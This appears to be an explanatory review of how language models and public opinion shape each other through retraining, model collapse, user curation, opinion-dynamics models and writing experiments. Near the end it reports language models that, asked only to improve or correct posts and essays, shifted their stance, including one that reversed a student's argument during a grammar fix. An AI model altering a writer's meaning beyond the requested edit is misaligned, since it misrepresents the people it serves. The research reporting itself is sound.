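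Even if a stable signal exists, it may not be the opinion people had before the model. In the ballot example, a forecast of p led to a yes vote of 60 + 0.25 × (p − 50). This can be written as 0.75 × 63.3 + 0.25 × p, which is Hardt's recursion with λ = 0.25 and a stable share of 63.3%, although only 60% favoured the measure before any forecast. Retraining restores the original opinion only if a model that matches public opinion does not change it, which is not the case for a forecast with a bandwagon effect.

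### When people keep the opinions they picked up

If people in the illustration keep their changed opinions, each round starts from the last round's share instead of from 60%. The public still starts at 60%, the model at 80%, and λ is still 0.3, so 66% of people say yes after the first round, as before. The developer fits the next model to 66%, and the share in the second round is 0.7 × 66 + 0.3 × 66 = 66%. Both the public and the model then stay at 66%.

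Calibration error is zero from then on, so an annual poll would match the model every year, even though the model has moved public opinion by six points. To detect the model's effect, someone would need a poll from before the first release and would have to rule out other causes.

*Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) calls a setting with this kind of memory stateful, because the population's earlier state affects its later one. *State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation* (Li and Wai, 2021) gives the example of a loan applicant who needs months to build a credit history after a bank changes its criteria. Farina and Perdomo mention music platforms, where what people listen to depends on everything the platform has recommended to them so far.

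In a stateful setting, a model and a population have to be stable together. Brown and colleagues define a stable pair as a model and a data distribution where the distribution stays the same while the model is in use, and the model is the best fit to that distribution. They use an example to show how memory makes convergence harder. The next outcome is 1 + ε × (the previous outcome) + ε × (the prediction). Retraining sets the prediction equal to the previous outcome, so each round multiplies the distance between successive models by 2ε, and retraining converges if ε is below 1/2. Without the previous-outcome term, it would converge for any ε below 1.

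In the opinion example, the corresponding weights are 0.7 on the previous opinion and 0.3 on the model. They add up to 1, the borderline at which a shift in opinion neither grows nor fades. Every share from 0% to 100% forms a stable pair with a model that matches it, and which pair the public ends up in depends only on history.

The timing of retraining also matters. Brown and colleagues study a developer who retrains only after people have finished reacting to the current model, which can save training costs. In the opinion example, waiting would be a mistake. While the 80% model stays in use, public opinion moves to 66%, 70.2% and 73.1%, and reaches 79.4% after ten rounds. By the time the developer polls people, their opinion almost matches the model's, so retraining changes almost nothing.

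Kehrenberg and colleagues treat the developer's problem as a Markov decision process, in which each action changes the situation for the next decision. The state is the population's current distribution of opinions, and the action is the choice of which model to deploy. Brown and colleagues' optimal strategy is the single model with the lowest error after the population has fully settled under it. If people keep the opinions they pick up from the model, and the developer measures squared error on individual answers, that model always gives the same answer, because the public eventually comes to give that answer too.

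Most people are probably somewhere between returning fully to their old views and never returning. Suppose that before each round people drift a tenth of the way back to 60%, and then consult the model. The gap between public opinion and 60% shrinks by 7% per round, since the drift affects only the 0.7 weight that people give to their own view. A public that had reached 66% would be at 62.9% ten rounds later. A weak stable signal does eventually bring opinion back to 60%, but for years the public would look much like one that had kept the new opinion permanently.

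### When the model exaggerates

The calculations so far assume that the model reproduces its data faithfully. Suppose instead that post-training sharpens the answers by squaring each share and rescaling so that they add up to 100%. Shares of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.36 and 0.16, which rescale to 69.2% and 30.8%. The first model is now fitted to the public's actual 60%, so its only error comes from sharpening. With λ = 0.3 and people who keep their opinions, the yes share becomes 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 69.2 = 62.8%. The developer fits the next model to 62.8%, sharpening turns that into 74.0%, and the public moves to 66.1%, with later rounds continuing towards unanimity.

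The table gives the yes share among the public in all four illustrations. The innate share is 60% in each.

| | People return to 60%, λ = 0.3 | People return to 60%, λ = 0.9 | People keep opinions, faithful model, λ = 0.3 | People keep opinions, sharpening model, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model's answers | 80% | 80% | 80% | 69.2% |
| Public after round 1 | 66.0% | 78.0% | 66.0% | 62.8% |
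| Round 2 | 61.8% | 76.2% | 66.0% | 66.1% |
| Round 3 | 60.5% | 74.6% | 66.0% | 70.1% |
| Round 5 | 60.0% | 71.8% | 66.0% | 78.9% |
| Round 10 | 60.0% | 67.0% | 66.0% | 94.8% |

Sharpening distorts public opinion much less when people return to their own views. With an innate share of 60% and λ = 0.3, the public settles at about 65.5% and the sharpened model at about 78%. The model permanently overstates the majority's share, but the minority view does not disappear.

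*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) had already proved a general result of this kind. In its setting, people label m new examples in each round, a model labels another k, and the developer retrains the model on everything collected so far. In a hypothetical example, two-thirds of the photos of female healthcare workers are labelled "nurse", and nothing in the photos shows whether a woman is a doctor or a nurse. A classifier that maximises accuracy labels all of them nurses, which raises the share of "nurse" labels in the next training set. A classifier that samples its labels in proportion to the data labels two-thirds of them nurses, so the share stays the same.

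Taori and Hashimoto call a training method consistently calibrated if the bias of its outputs differs from the bias of its training data by at most δ, whatever labels those data contain. With m human labels for every k model labels, the drift from the human labels then never exceeds δ × (m + k)/m, however many rounds pass. Squaring and rescaling raises a share by at most about 15 points, so δ is about 15 points, and with 70 human labels for every 30 model labels the limit is 15/0.7, or about 21 points. The sharpened model that settles at 78% has drifted 18 points. But when people keep their changed opinions, no human labels are unaffected by the model, so m is zero and the formula gives no limit.

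Their experiments mostly fit the theory. They trained image classifiers on a dataset in which half the pictures were of dogs. Over 90 rounds, the share of dog predictions rose by only 0.8 points when models labelled 80% of the new pictures and by 0.3 points when they labelled half. In photos of everyday activities, they looked at categories in which about 70% of the people were labelled female. The first model already predicted "female" 90% of the time, so its calibration error was large. After 16 rounds, the share of female predictions was 97% when models labelled 80% of the new photos and 95% when they labelled half.

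For text, they trained the small language model GPT-2 to complete sentences and compared two ways of generating the completions. Nucleus sampling draws words at random from the most probable ones, while beam search looks for the most probable text overall. They counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. Over 13 rounds, the average number per completion rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with nucleus sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. The beam search figure exceeded the theoretical limit, which was possible because beam search was not guaranteed to be calibrated.

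Sampling doesn't always reproduce the split in public opinion either. The nucleus sampling in this experiment drew only from the most probable words that together covered 90% of the probability. With that setting, a model calibrated to a public split 95% to 5% between two one-word answers would never give the minority answer.

### Rare views go first

In Hardt's exact theory, a model that trains only on its own output never changes. Real models do change, because they learn from limited samples and training is imperfect. Over several generations their output gets worse and less varied, which researchers call model collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) recounts that Shumailov and colleagues distinguish an early stage, in which the model loses rare cases, from a late stage, in which its output narrows and no longer resembles the original data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026)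 also reports that performance on rare cases deteriorates early, and that a high share of synthetic data in each round speeds up the collapse.

Chance alone can remove a rare opinion. Suppose one person in a thousand holds some view and a faithful model generates 1,000 answers for its successor to learn from. The probability that none of them expresses the view is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37%. The successor would then have no examples of the view, and training on its own output wouldn't bring it back. The loss would barely change a calibration score, since the total variation distance would rise by only 0.001.

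Researchers disagree about how much human data prevents collapse. Dohmatob and colleagues proved that a synthetic share as small as 0.1% can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows, which they call strong model collapse. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues found a much milder effect when developers keep their old data. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories, generated a new dataset from each model, and used it to train the next one. The error rose with every generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, and it rose faster when they sampled at a low temperature, which favours common words. The error stayed level or fell when they added the new stories to the originals.

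Part of the disagreement is over definitions. In their theory, Gerstgrasser and colleagues count a loop as collapsing only if the error grows without limit, so a model can avoid collapse by their definition and still be worse than one trained entirely on human data. In their experiment with images of faces, diversity fell somewhat even when they kept the original photos. The later models still varied the main features, such as gender, but no longer seemed to generate details such as glasses. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) argues that some stability results have been misread, because a condition on the share of real data may be enough to prevent collapse without being necessary.

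In these experiments, machine-written text enters the training set while the human text stays the same. *Context Collapse* lists provenance filtering as one remedy, which identifies synthetic content so that developers can leave it out. Filtering wouldn't help if the influence came through people. If someone changes her mind after talking to a chatbot and then writes her own post about it, the post is human text, and a filter that works properly will keep it.

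Another limitation, noted in *SIGMA* (2026), is that most of this research follows a single model that trains on its own output, whereas the synthetic text on the internet comes from many models.

### When users choose which answers survive

People also select what models learn from. Image generators often show four pictures per request, and the one the user picks may end up in a training set. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) proved in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* that if users pick according to a fixed reward, retraining only on the chosen outputs drives the average reward to its maximum and removes all variation in reward. When each user chooses among very many candidates, t rounds of this give the same model as reward training with a penalty of strength 1/t for departing from the original model. Users' choices alone can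 therefore produce the sharpening that developers introduce in post-training.

Repeated retraining can push a model's answers toward the majority opinion even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 60% of people would say yes and always will. Each person sees two answers from the model and keeps the one they agree with, or keeps the shared answer if both are the same. The model is then retrained on the kept answers. If the model answers yes with probability p, the yes share among the kept answers is p² + 2p(1 − p) × 0.6. Starting from 60%, this gives 64.8% after one round, 69.4% after two, and about 93% after ten. The share rises because people keep the majority's answer more often when the two answers differ, which makes that answer more common in the next round.

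Ferbach and colleagues also show that a positive share of real data keeps the model within a bounded distance of the original distribution, but doesn't bring it all the way back. In the opinion example, if half the training data came directly from a poll at 60%, the model would settle at about 64.6%.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) also models changes in the users, whose preferences move slightly towards whatever the new model produces after each round. The researchers prove that if training uses only chosen outputs, any single item can take over, provided it starts with a large enough advantage. They tested this on a model that initially generated ten kinds of images in roughly equal numbers. Airplanes went from about 10% to more than 95% of the output in 20 rounds when the simulated users initially preferred them, and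 cats took over when the users initially preferred cats. When 90% of the training images in each round were real, all ten kinds stayed close to equal shares under either starting preference.

Wei and colleagues' theorem does not cover that last result. It guarantees a single end state only if the synthetic share is below a threshold that depends on how strictly users follow their preferences. At the strictness used in the experiments, the threshold is about one part in ten billion, but the synthetic share was 10%. They say that their constants are worst cases and that larger shares work in practice. The simulated users moved only 1% of the way towards the model in each round, so airplanes took over mostly through selection and much less through changing tastes.

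Wei and colleagues also show that the composition of the real data can protect a minority. They set a minimum of 8% for each of four kinds of image, then calculated the smallest amount of real images, and the mix of kinds, that would maintain it. Real images then made up only 33% of each round's data, and all four kinds stayed above the minimum. When real images made up half of the data but were split equally among the four kinds, all four fell below it. The equivalent for opinion would be to over-sample minority views so that they survive repeated retraining at a chosen level.

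Some people select answers insincerely. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, Wei and Zhang (2025) had attackers choose outputs to push the model away from what users wanted. Adding a limited amount of real data didn't protect the model.

### When badly served people leave

Retraining can also shift a model's answers when the people who supply the data change, even if nobody changes their opinion. Suppose a public is split 60/40 between "yes" and "no", and in every round a tenth of the remaining "no" supporters stop using the model because it rarely gives their view. The "yes" share among users rises to 62.5% after one round, 64.9% after two and 81% after ten. If the developer retrains on users' conversations, the model's answers shift toward "yes" as well. *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025) similarly describes groups that grow or shrink depending on how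 accurate a model is for each of them. This is a special case of Brown and colleagues' stateful setting, because the next mix of groups depends on the current mix and on the model.

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) simulated such a loop with language models in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*. The loop is "self-consuming" because each model trains on text from the previous one, and "performative" because a badly served group sends fewer requests. In one experiment, models continued news articles from left-leaning and right-leaning outlets. The researchers treated the right-leaning group as better served and reduced the left-leaning group's share of the prompts each round. A separate classifier then judged the political lean of the models' continuations of a balanced set of 1,000 articles.

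When left-leaning prompts were reduced and each version of Llama-3.1-8B was trained on synthetic text starting from the previous version, the share of right-leaning continuations rose from 55.9% to 71.4% in three rounds. With the same reduction but real articles as training data, it reached only 59.8%. In this setup, the reduction had a small effect on its own and a much larger one when combined with synthetic text. The gap was narrower when each version started again from the base model, at about 65% with synthetic text and 61% with real articles. Keeping the old data slowed the increase in most tests but did not reverse it.

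They also measured models' accuracy on easy and hard mathematics problems, treating people who ask easy questions as the better served group. The accuracy gap between the groups shrank over the rounds while overall accuracy fell. Equal treatment of the groups is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that the loop is harmless.

In these experiments, the researchers simulated users leaving by reducing the badly served group's share on a fixed schedule, because data on how people respond to deployed systems aren't publicly available. The results show what a loop does if dissatisfied groups withdraw at a given speed, but not whether real groups withdraw or how fast.

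A developer who knows which group each user belongs to can correct for departures the way pollsters do, by giving more weight to the remaining members of a shrinking group. The correction works as long as enough members remain and they think like those who left. If the people who disagreed most with the model left, the weighted figures will still understate their view.

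## What changes when people also influence one another?

A model that predicts everyone's opinion perfectly can still make a population more uniform if its users also talk to one another. In the examples so far, people responded only to a model, so someone who received a correct prediction of her own view had no reason to change it. If she also argues with her neighbours, the prediction reflects the compromise she last reached with them, and their next conversation starts from that compromise.

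### Averaging with the neighbours

Models of opinion formation often treat an opinion as a number, from 0 for completely against a proposal to 1 for completely in favour. In 1974 Morris DeGroot proposed that people repeatedly replace their opinion with the average of the opinions around them, which leads to full agreement in most networks. Real disagreements last longer than that, so in 1990 Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen gave each person an anchor. *Countering Election Sway* (2025) describes their two kinds of opinion. The innate opinion is private and fixed, while the expressed opinion is public and changes under peer pressure. After each exchange of views:

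expressed opinion = (1 − a) × innate opinion + a × average of the neighbours' expressed opinions

The peer weight a runs from 0, for someone who ignores the neighbours, to 1, for someone with no anchor at all.

Suppose Ann opposes a charge for driving into the city centre (0), Ben supports it (1), and both have a peer weight of 0.5. After one exchange both are at 0.5. In the second, their innate views pull them back to 0.25 and 0.75. The third brings them to 0.375 and 0.625, and they eventually settle at 0.33 and 0.67. Conversation has then cut the gap between them from 1 to 0.33, and further conversation won't reduce it.

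The model is simple, but it has some empirical support. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies that tested it in experiments with people and on real-world data.

### Adding a platform that learns from the conversations

Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner (2026), in *Opinion Dynamics in Learning Systems*, put a digital platform into this model. Each round has three steps:

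1. The platform predicts each person's opinion and shows them content to match. The person starts the round at (1 − λ) × innate opinion + λ × prediction, where λ is model influence as before.
2. People exchange views with their neighbours as in the Friedkin–Johnsen model, but their anchor is now this starting opinion.
3. The platform observes the expressed opinions and refits its predictions to them.

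The main results are about perfect prediction, where the platform's next prediction for each person is exactly the opinion that person last expressed. The first predictions equal the innate opinions, so the first round is an ordinary Friedkin–Johnsen conversation.

Ann and Ben therefore end the first round at 0.33 and 0.67, and the platform predicts those values. With λ = 0.5, Ann starts the second round at 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.33 = 0.17 and Ben at 0.83. Their conversation shrinks any starting gap to a third of its size, so the gap of 0.67 becomes 0.22. The gap is 0.204 at the end of the next round and approaches 0.20 in later rounds.

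The same two steps give the general formula. If the last round ended with a gap g, the new starting gap is (1 − λ) + λg, and conversation divides it by three. The gap stops changing when g = ((1 − λ) + λg)/3, so g = (1 − λ)/(3 − λ). This is 0.33 without a platform, 0.20 at λ = 0.5 and 0.05 at λ = 0.9. Once the gap stops changing, each prediction is correct and the platform is performatively stable.

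Conversation is essential to this result. If Ann and Ben had a peer weight of 0, the platform would predict 0 and 1 forever and their opinions would stay there, whatever λ is. But even a small peer weight is enough to narrow the gap. At 0.1, conversation alone leaves a gap of 0.82, and a platform with λ = 0.9 reduces it to 0.31, because the platform carries each small compromise into the next round, where further compromise adds to it.

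### From two people to a network

Wu and colleagues prove that the loop has exactly one equilibrium on any connected network in which at least one person has a peer weight below 1. Retraining converges to it however strong the platform's influence is. The theorem of Perdomo and colleagues required weak influence, but this one doesn't because everyone's opinion is an average of existing opinions and so stays within their range. Stronger influence does slow convergence. In the long run, each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most the highest λ in the population, so the most susceptible person limits the guaranteed speed. If that person's λ is 0.9, halving the distance can take about seven rounds.

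The next result assumes that everyone has the same number of neighbours, the same peer weight and the same λ. The average opinion then equals the average innate opinion, with or without the platform, but the variance falls as λ rises, so the platform moves people's opinions closer together.

The average can move when some people have more neighbours than others. Suppose Ben also knows Carla, who opposes the charge as Ann does, and the two women don't know each other. The average innate opinion is 0.33. Conversation raises the average expressed opinion to 0.44, because Ben influences both women, while each of them is only half of what he hears. A perfectly predicting platform with λ = 0.9 raises it to 0.49, and the average approaches 0.5 as λ approaches 1. The platform is neutral on the charge, but it strengthens the advantage Ben already had from knowing more people.

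As λ approaches 1 for everyone, opinions on any connected network approach a single shared value, provided each peer weight is strictly between 0 and 1. The Friedkin–Johnsen model alone can't produce this consensus when innate opinions differ. DeGroot's model can, but only when nobody has an anchor, and even then not on every network. For example, two people who start with opinions 0 and 1 and copy each other would swap opinions forever. Full consensus is the extreme case because a person with λ = 1 brings no view of their own to the platform.

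People who have no contact can also influence one another. *How predictions drive consensus*, a summary for general readers from the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, gives an everyday example. Someone looks at five products on Amazon and buys a laptop, and the next day Amazon recommends that laptop to a stranger who looks at the same five products. In the formal version, the platform observes only some people and predicts their average opinion for everyone else. Suppose it observes Ann and Ben, whose average is 0.5, and predicts 0.5 for Dan, who opposes the charge, never discusses it and has never met Ann. With λ = 0.5, Dan settles at 0.25. If Ann had supported the charge from the start, the average would have been 1 and Dan would have settled at 0.5.

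The last theorem is about deliberate steering. In a group of ten people who all know each other, everyone starts at 0 and has a peer weight of 0.5. The platform keeps predicting 1 for one of them, who has λ = 0.5, and predicts the others accurately. One of the ten never uses the platform. If the other eight ignore the platform too, conversation alone moves the non-user to 0.026. If the eight have λ = 0.9, the non-user ends at 0.078, about three times as far, because the platform's accurate predictions keep repeating to the eight what they picked up from the person being steered. Wu and colleagues conclude that standard ways of measuring a platform's effect may understate it. In this example, a study that treated the non-user as an unaffected comparison would subtract part of the platform's effect.

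### The Pokec simulations

To test whether their results hold outside their assumptions, Wu and colleagues used data from Pokec, an online social network. They took a connected group of 2,163 people from more than 1.6 million anonymised profiles. They scored the sentiment of what each person had written about their relation to smoking, and treated the score as that person's innate opinion. The average λ was about 0.9 and the average peer weight about 0.1. The platform had the opinions of 80% of the group and predicted the rest. Each simulation had 30 rounds of retraining, with 100 exchanges between neighbours in each round.

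They compared perfect prediction with three cruder methods: the average, a linear regression and a small neural network. Under all four, the variance of opinions ended at approximately zero, below both its innate level and the level that conversation alone produces. It need not reach exactly zero, since weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would still leave Ann and Ben 0.31 apart. In further runs with perfect prediction and the same λ for everyone, a higher λ gave a lower variance, even though people in this network have different numbers of neighbours.

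Influence also spread in two other simulations. In one, a person with a peer weight of 0 ended at a different opinion after the researchers set the innate opinions of 10% of the observed people to 1. In the other, the platform steered 10% of the network towards 1, and a person who ignored the platform drifted further from their innate opinion with each retraining. Results with the neural network were less predictable, and in some of those runs opinions diverged without a clear trend.

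The network and the starting opinions on smoking are real data from Pokec, but people's reactions to the predictions are simulated. The simulation assumes a λ of 0.9, which is close to the extreme at which the theory predicts consensus. It also keeps everyone's weights fixed. If people came to trust a platform more each time it agreed with them, λ would rise as the loop ran.

Other models of platforms reach the opposite conclusion about diversity. *Social Learning under Platform Influence* (Candogan, Immorlica and colleagues, 2022) models two groups of people who respond to both their neighbours and the content a platform shows them. Consensus was likely when the platform was weak and there were many connections between people who started with different opinions, while a strong platform made persistent disagreement and high polarization likely. Strong influence therefore doesn't always produce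 uniformity, and the result presumably depends on what the platform shows to whom.

### Individual predictions and calibrated answers

The platform in Wu and colleagues predicts each person's opinion separately, so Ann receives a prediction of her own opinion. A calibrated language model instead draws its answers from the opinions of the whole population, so Ann and Ben have the same chance of receiving any given answer.

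If each of them receives many answers and responds to the average, which is 0.5, the calibrated model brings them closer together than the individual predictions did. Their gap starts at 1 − λ, and conversation reduces it to (1 − λ)/3, which is 0.17 at λ = 0.5 and 0.03 at λ = 0.9. Even if they never talked, the same pull towards the middle that Dan felt would leave them 1 − λ apart under the calibrated model, compared with 1 under perfect individual prediction.

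However, people who ask only once each get a single answer, which can make their opinions diverge. Suppose everyone is mildly in favour of the charge, at 0.6, and λ is 0.3. The model says yes to 60% of them, who move to 0.72, and no to 40%, who move to 0.42. The average is still 0.6, but the two groups, which started with the same opinion, now differ by 0.3. Whether a calibrated model narrows or widens disagreement therefore depends partly on how many answers each person sees, which there is no reason to include in the individual-prediction model.

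### Copying one opinion at a time

On many questions people switch from one side to the other, as voters do, instead of averaging. In the voter model, which Richard Holley and Thomas Liggett introduced in 1975, each person holds one of two opinions and, at random moments, copies the opinion of a randomly chosen neighbour. A person who adopts whatever a calibrated chatbot answers does nearly the same thing, except that the chatbot in effect picks the neighbour from the entire population.

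Suppose 60% of people say yes. The next person to copy switches from no to yes with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and from yes to no with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Because these probabilities are equal, the expected share of people who say yes stays at 60% forever. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale.

The actual share still changes by chance. Once it reaches 0% or 100%, it stays there, because nobody is left to copy the other opinion from. A finite population eventually reaches one of these two values. Because the expected share is always 60%, the population ends up unanimous for yes with probability 60% and unanimous for no with probability 40%. Perfect calibration therefore preserves the split only as an average over many possible histories.

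Unanimity takes a very long time to reach when both camps are large. If each person copies once per round on average, 1,000 people who start at 60/40 need about 670 rounds, and the time grows in proportion to the population, so this is irrelevant for a country. Rare views can disappear much faster, even in a large country. A view that only one person holds has a 91% chance of disappearing within ten rounds, compared with 39% for a view with ten holders and less than 0.01% for one with 100.

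A chatbot calibrated to national opinion may also change which minority views survive. People usually copy those around them, so members of a minority concentrated in one town or congregation mostly copy one another. If they consulted the chatbot, most of the answers they received would be the national majority's. The total number of people holding the minority view would stay the same on average, but they would be more scattered, and fewer would know anyone who agreed.

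A few people who never change their opinion can determine where the average opinion settles. Modellers call them zealots, and they act as the stable signal, as innate opinions do in the Friedkin–Johnsen model. If 1% of a population always says yes, 3% always says no and everyone else copies other people, the long-run average is 25% yes, even if 60% said yes at the beginning. *Voter model can accurately predict individual opinions in online populations* (Vendeville, 2025) tested a version with zealots on Twitter data from the 2017 French presidential election. The model's equilibrium corresponded strongly to individual users' political leanings. This match shows that copying and stubbornness can reproduce a pattern of opinions, which is weaker evidence than observing people copy.

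### Assistants that lean one way

The loops above don't change the average opinion, at least on regular networks, because the software repeats opinions without adding any. Tsirtsis and colleagues instead study an AI system that rewrites what people say to each other, like a button that improves a draft post. In their model, each neighbour's opinion x arrives as m × x + (1 − m) × ν, where ν is the opinion the AI treats as neutral and 1 − m is how strongly it pulls opinions towards ν. They compare the AI to an "invisible neighbor" who influences everyone and whose own opinion never changes.

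Suppose everyone's innate opinion is 0.5, ν is 1 and m is 0.9. The AI then changes an opinion of 0.5 to 0.55, and few users would notice a change of five points. With a peer weight of 0.5, the population settles at 0.545, a total shift about the size of a single edit. With a peer weight of 0.9, it settles at 0.74. The shift accumulates because people adopt part of the edited opinion and express it, and the AI then edits it again. A calibrated AI would be the case where ν follows the current average, so on a regular network it would bring people's opinions closer together without moving that average.

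They also measured the lean of real systems by asking nine language models from five families to draft or improve social media posts on contested topics, with instructions to preserve the author's meaning. When improving posts, the models mostly shifted opinions in similar directions. For example, Google's gemma-3-12b-it moved posts on feminism towards support and posts on atheism towards opposition. The lean correlated only moderately (0.41) with the opinion a model gave when asked directly, and on atheism the two pointed in opposite directions. A model's stated opinions are therefore an unreliable guide to how it will edit.

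### Shared assistants and personal ones

Shared assistants can also make people's writing more alike. Later experiments measure this, while *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) models the effect of repeated use theoretically. It describes a writer's style by how often they use each of a set of features, such as particular words or sentence structures. In the model, each writer has a preferred style and moves gradually towards a mixture of that style and the assistant's, with weight λ on the assistant's.

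The comparison covers three kinds of assistant. The first is the same for everybody and never changes. The second is also the same for everybody, but its developer keeps updating it on what the writers produce. The third is personalized to each writer, and its updates combine that writer's own text, weighted by ρ, with the population's average, weighted by 1 − ρ.

Take two writers who prefer to use contractions, such as "don't", 20% and 80% of the time, and let λ be 0.5. The fixed assistant uses contractions 10% of the time. The writers end up as follows:

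| Assistant | First writer | Second writer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 80% | 60 points |
| Shared, fixed | 15% | 45% | 30 points |
| Shared, updated | 35% | 65% | 30 points |
| Personal, ρ = 2/3 | 27.5% | 72.5% | 45 points |
| Personal, ρ = 1 | 20% | 80% | 60 points |

Updating a shared assistant changes where the writers end up but not how far apart they are. The fixed assistant pulls both writers towards its own 10%, while the updated one drifts to their average of 50% and pulls them towards that. Thejaswi and colleagues prove that the gap between writers is the same with either assistant whenever all writers have the same λ. Personal assistants preserve more of the gap, and with ρ = 1 they preserve all of it.

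The last row seems to contradict the finding that a perfectly personalised platform makes people more alike, but that finding depends on people also influencing one another. Writers in this model respond only to their assistants, like Ann and Ben when their peer weight was 0 and perfect prediction changed nothing. If the two writers also adopted each other's habits, their personal assistants would pass on the resulting compromise.

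Thejaswi and colleagues simulated 100 writers and ten features over 200 steps, with a different λ for each writer, and averaged 100 runs. They measured diversity as the average Jensen-Shannon divergence between pairs of writers, which began at about 0.175. Diversity ended at 0.057 with a shared assistant that learns from everyone (ρ = 0) and at 0.171 with fully personal assistants. The updated shared assistant now left less diversity than the fixed one, which is possible because λ varied between writers. In all three cases, diversity fell below its final level after about five steps and then partly recovered, so an early measurement would have overstated the eventual loss. The parameters aren't estimates of real behaviour, and the model covers style, not opinions.

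Finally, Thejaswi and colleagues let the writers choose λ themselves. Writing like the assistant makes a text easier to read but less authentic, and everyone benefits when other writers are distinctive. Each writer ignores the benefit that their own distinctiveness has for others, so they conform too much. With a weight of 3 on readability, 1 on authenticity and 1 on distinctiveness, each writer chooses λ = 0.67, while λ = 0.5 would be best for the group. Diversity, measured by squared differences, would be 2.25 times as high at λ = 0.5, a ratio they call the price of monoculture.

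The price depends on how much people value distinctiveness. If they don't value it at all, as may be the case with spelling, the price is 1 and they lose nothing by converging. The result also assumes that writers differ from the assistant in unrelated ways. If two writers share a quirk and one gives it up, the other can become more distinctive.

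## Does writing with a language model make texts more alike?

Several experiments have found that people who write with a language model produce more similar texts. The effect depends on how much of the writing they hand over to the model, and on whether one compares style (vocabulary, sentence structure and tone), content (ideas and evidence) or stance (the side a text takes). Two newspaper editorials can share a style and take opposite sides. If a developer fits the next model to what people write, stance matters most, because that model copies the share of texts on each side.

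### Early experiments

Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, compared argumentative essays that people wrote alone, with help from the base model GPT-3, or with help from InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback. Essays by different authors were significantly more similar when people used InstructGPT, and varied less in vocabulary and content. GPT-3 had no significant effect. The words people typed themselves stayed just as varied, so the loss of variety came mainly from InstructGPT's text.

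Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that access to a model's ideas made individual fictional stories better but more similar to one another. In a cross-cultural study, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) found that AI suggestions moved people's writing towards Western styles.

### Letting the model write

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) studied stance as well as style in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*. They recruited 100 native English speakers in the United States through Prolific, a site for paid study participants, to write an essay on the question "Does money lead to happiness?" They randomly assigned 45 people to write without a language model and let the other 55 use gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, however they liked.

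Of the 55 people who used the model, 28 reported that it wrote less than 40% of their text, and their chat transcripts matched this. They mostly looked up information or asked for advice, and some refused to let the model write anything. The other 27 let it write much of their essays.

Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, then classified each essay's answer as yes, no or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among the heavy users than in the group without a model (p = 0.017). This increase is relative, so if 30% of the unassisted essays had been neutral, about 51% of the heavy users' essays would have been.

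The heavy users' essays also contained half as many pronouns and relied more on statistics and expert opinion than on personal experience. On a map of the essays by meaning, they formed a tight cluster away from the unassisted essays, while the light users' essays were mixed in with the unassisted ones. Heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, yet were about as satisfied with them as the control group.

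Access to the model was random, but people chose how much to use it. Those who had it write their essays may have cared less about the question or had no firm view on it, and they might have written neutral essays anyway. Comparing the full groups of 55 and 45 people would avoid this problem. If the light users were neutral as often as the control group, that comparison would show a rise in neutral essays of about a third instead of 69%. Abdulhai and colleagues infer that the heavy users' essays fail to convey their actual opinions, but they didn't measure those opinions separately, and "it depends" is a reasonable answer to this question.

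*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) avoided the selection problem by comparing everyone who was allowed to use AI with everyone who wasn't. The 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. About 70% of those allowed to use AI did so, mostly GPT-4o. The share of text that a detector flagged as AI-generated rose by 22 percentage points, and graders rated the essays 0.34 standard deviations higher, but the essays were no more alike than the control group's.

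This doesn't necessarily contradict the other trial. Contractor and Reyes found that 56% of the students with access asked ChatGPT to explain concepts and only 29% asked it to draft text, so most resembled the light users. Students working on the same topic also received the same introductory reading, which probably made the unassisted essays fairly similar. With three topics and two essay questions per topic, only about 18 students per group answered each question, so the comparison could have missed a modest effect.

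### Asking for an edit

Writers might avoid these effects by asking the model only to improve a finished draft. To test this, Abdulhai and colleagues used essays that 86 university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had argued for or against self-driving cars, received comments from a human expert and revised the draft. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to gpt-5-mini, gemini-2.5-flash and claude-3.5-haiku to compare each model's revision with the student's.

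They represented each text as an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The students' revisions moved their essays a short distance in many directions. The models' revisions moved the essays further and mostly in the same direction, whichever company had made the model. The models also replaced more words. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the word frequencies of the draft and the revision was 0.2 to 0.3 for the students. It averaged 0.48 for claude-3.5-haiku, the model that changed the essays least, and exceeded 0.7 for many of gpt-5-mini's revisions.

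Some revisions changed the argument. One student wrote that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks. When asked to correct the grammar, the Claude model kept the conclusion but reversed the reason, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. The models tended to move the essays towards support for self-driving cars.

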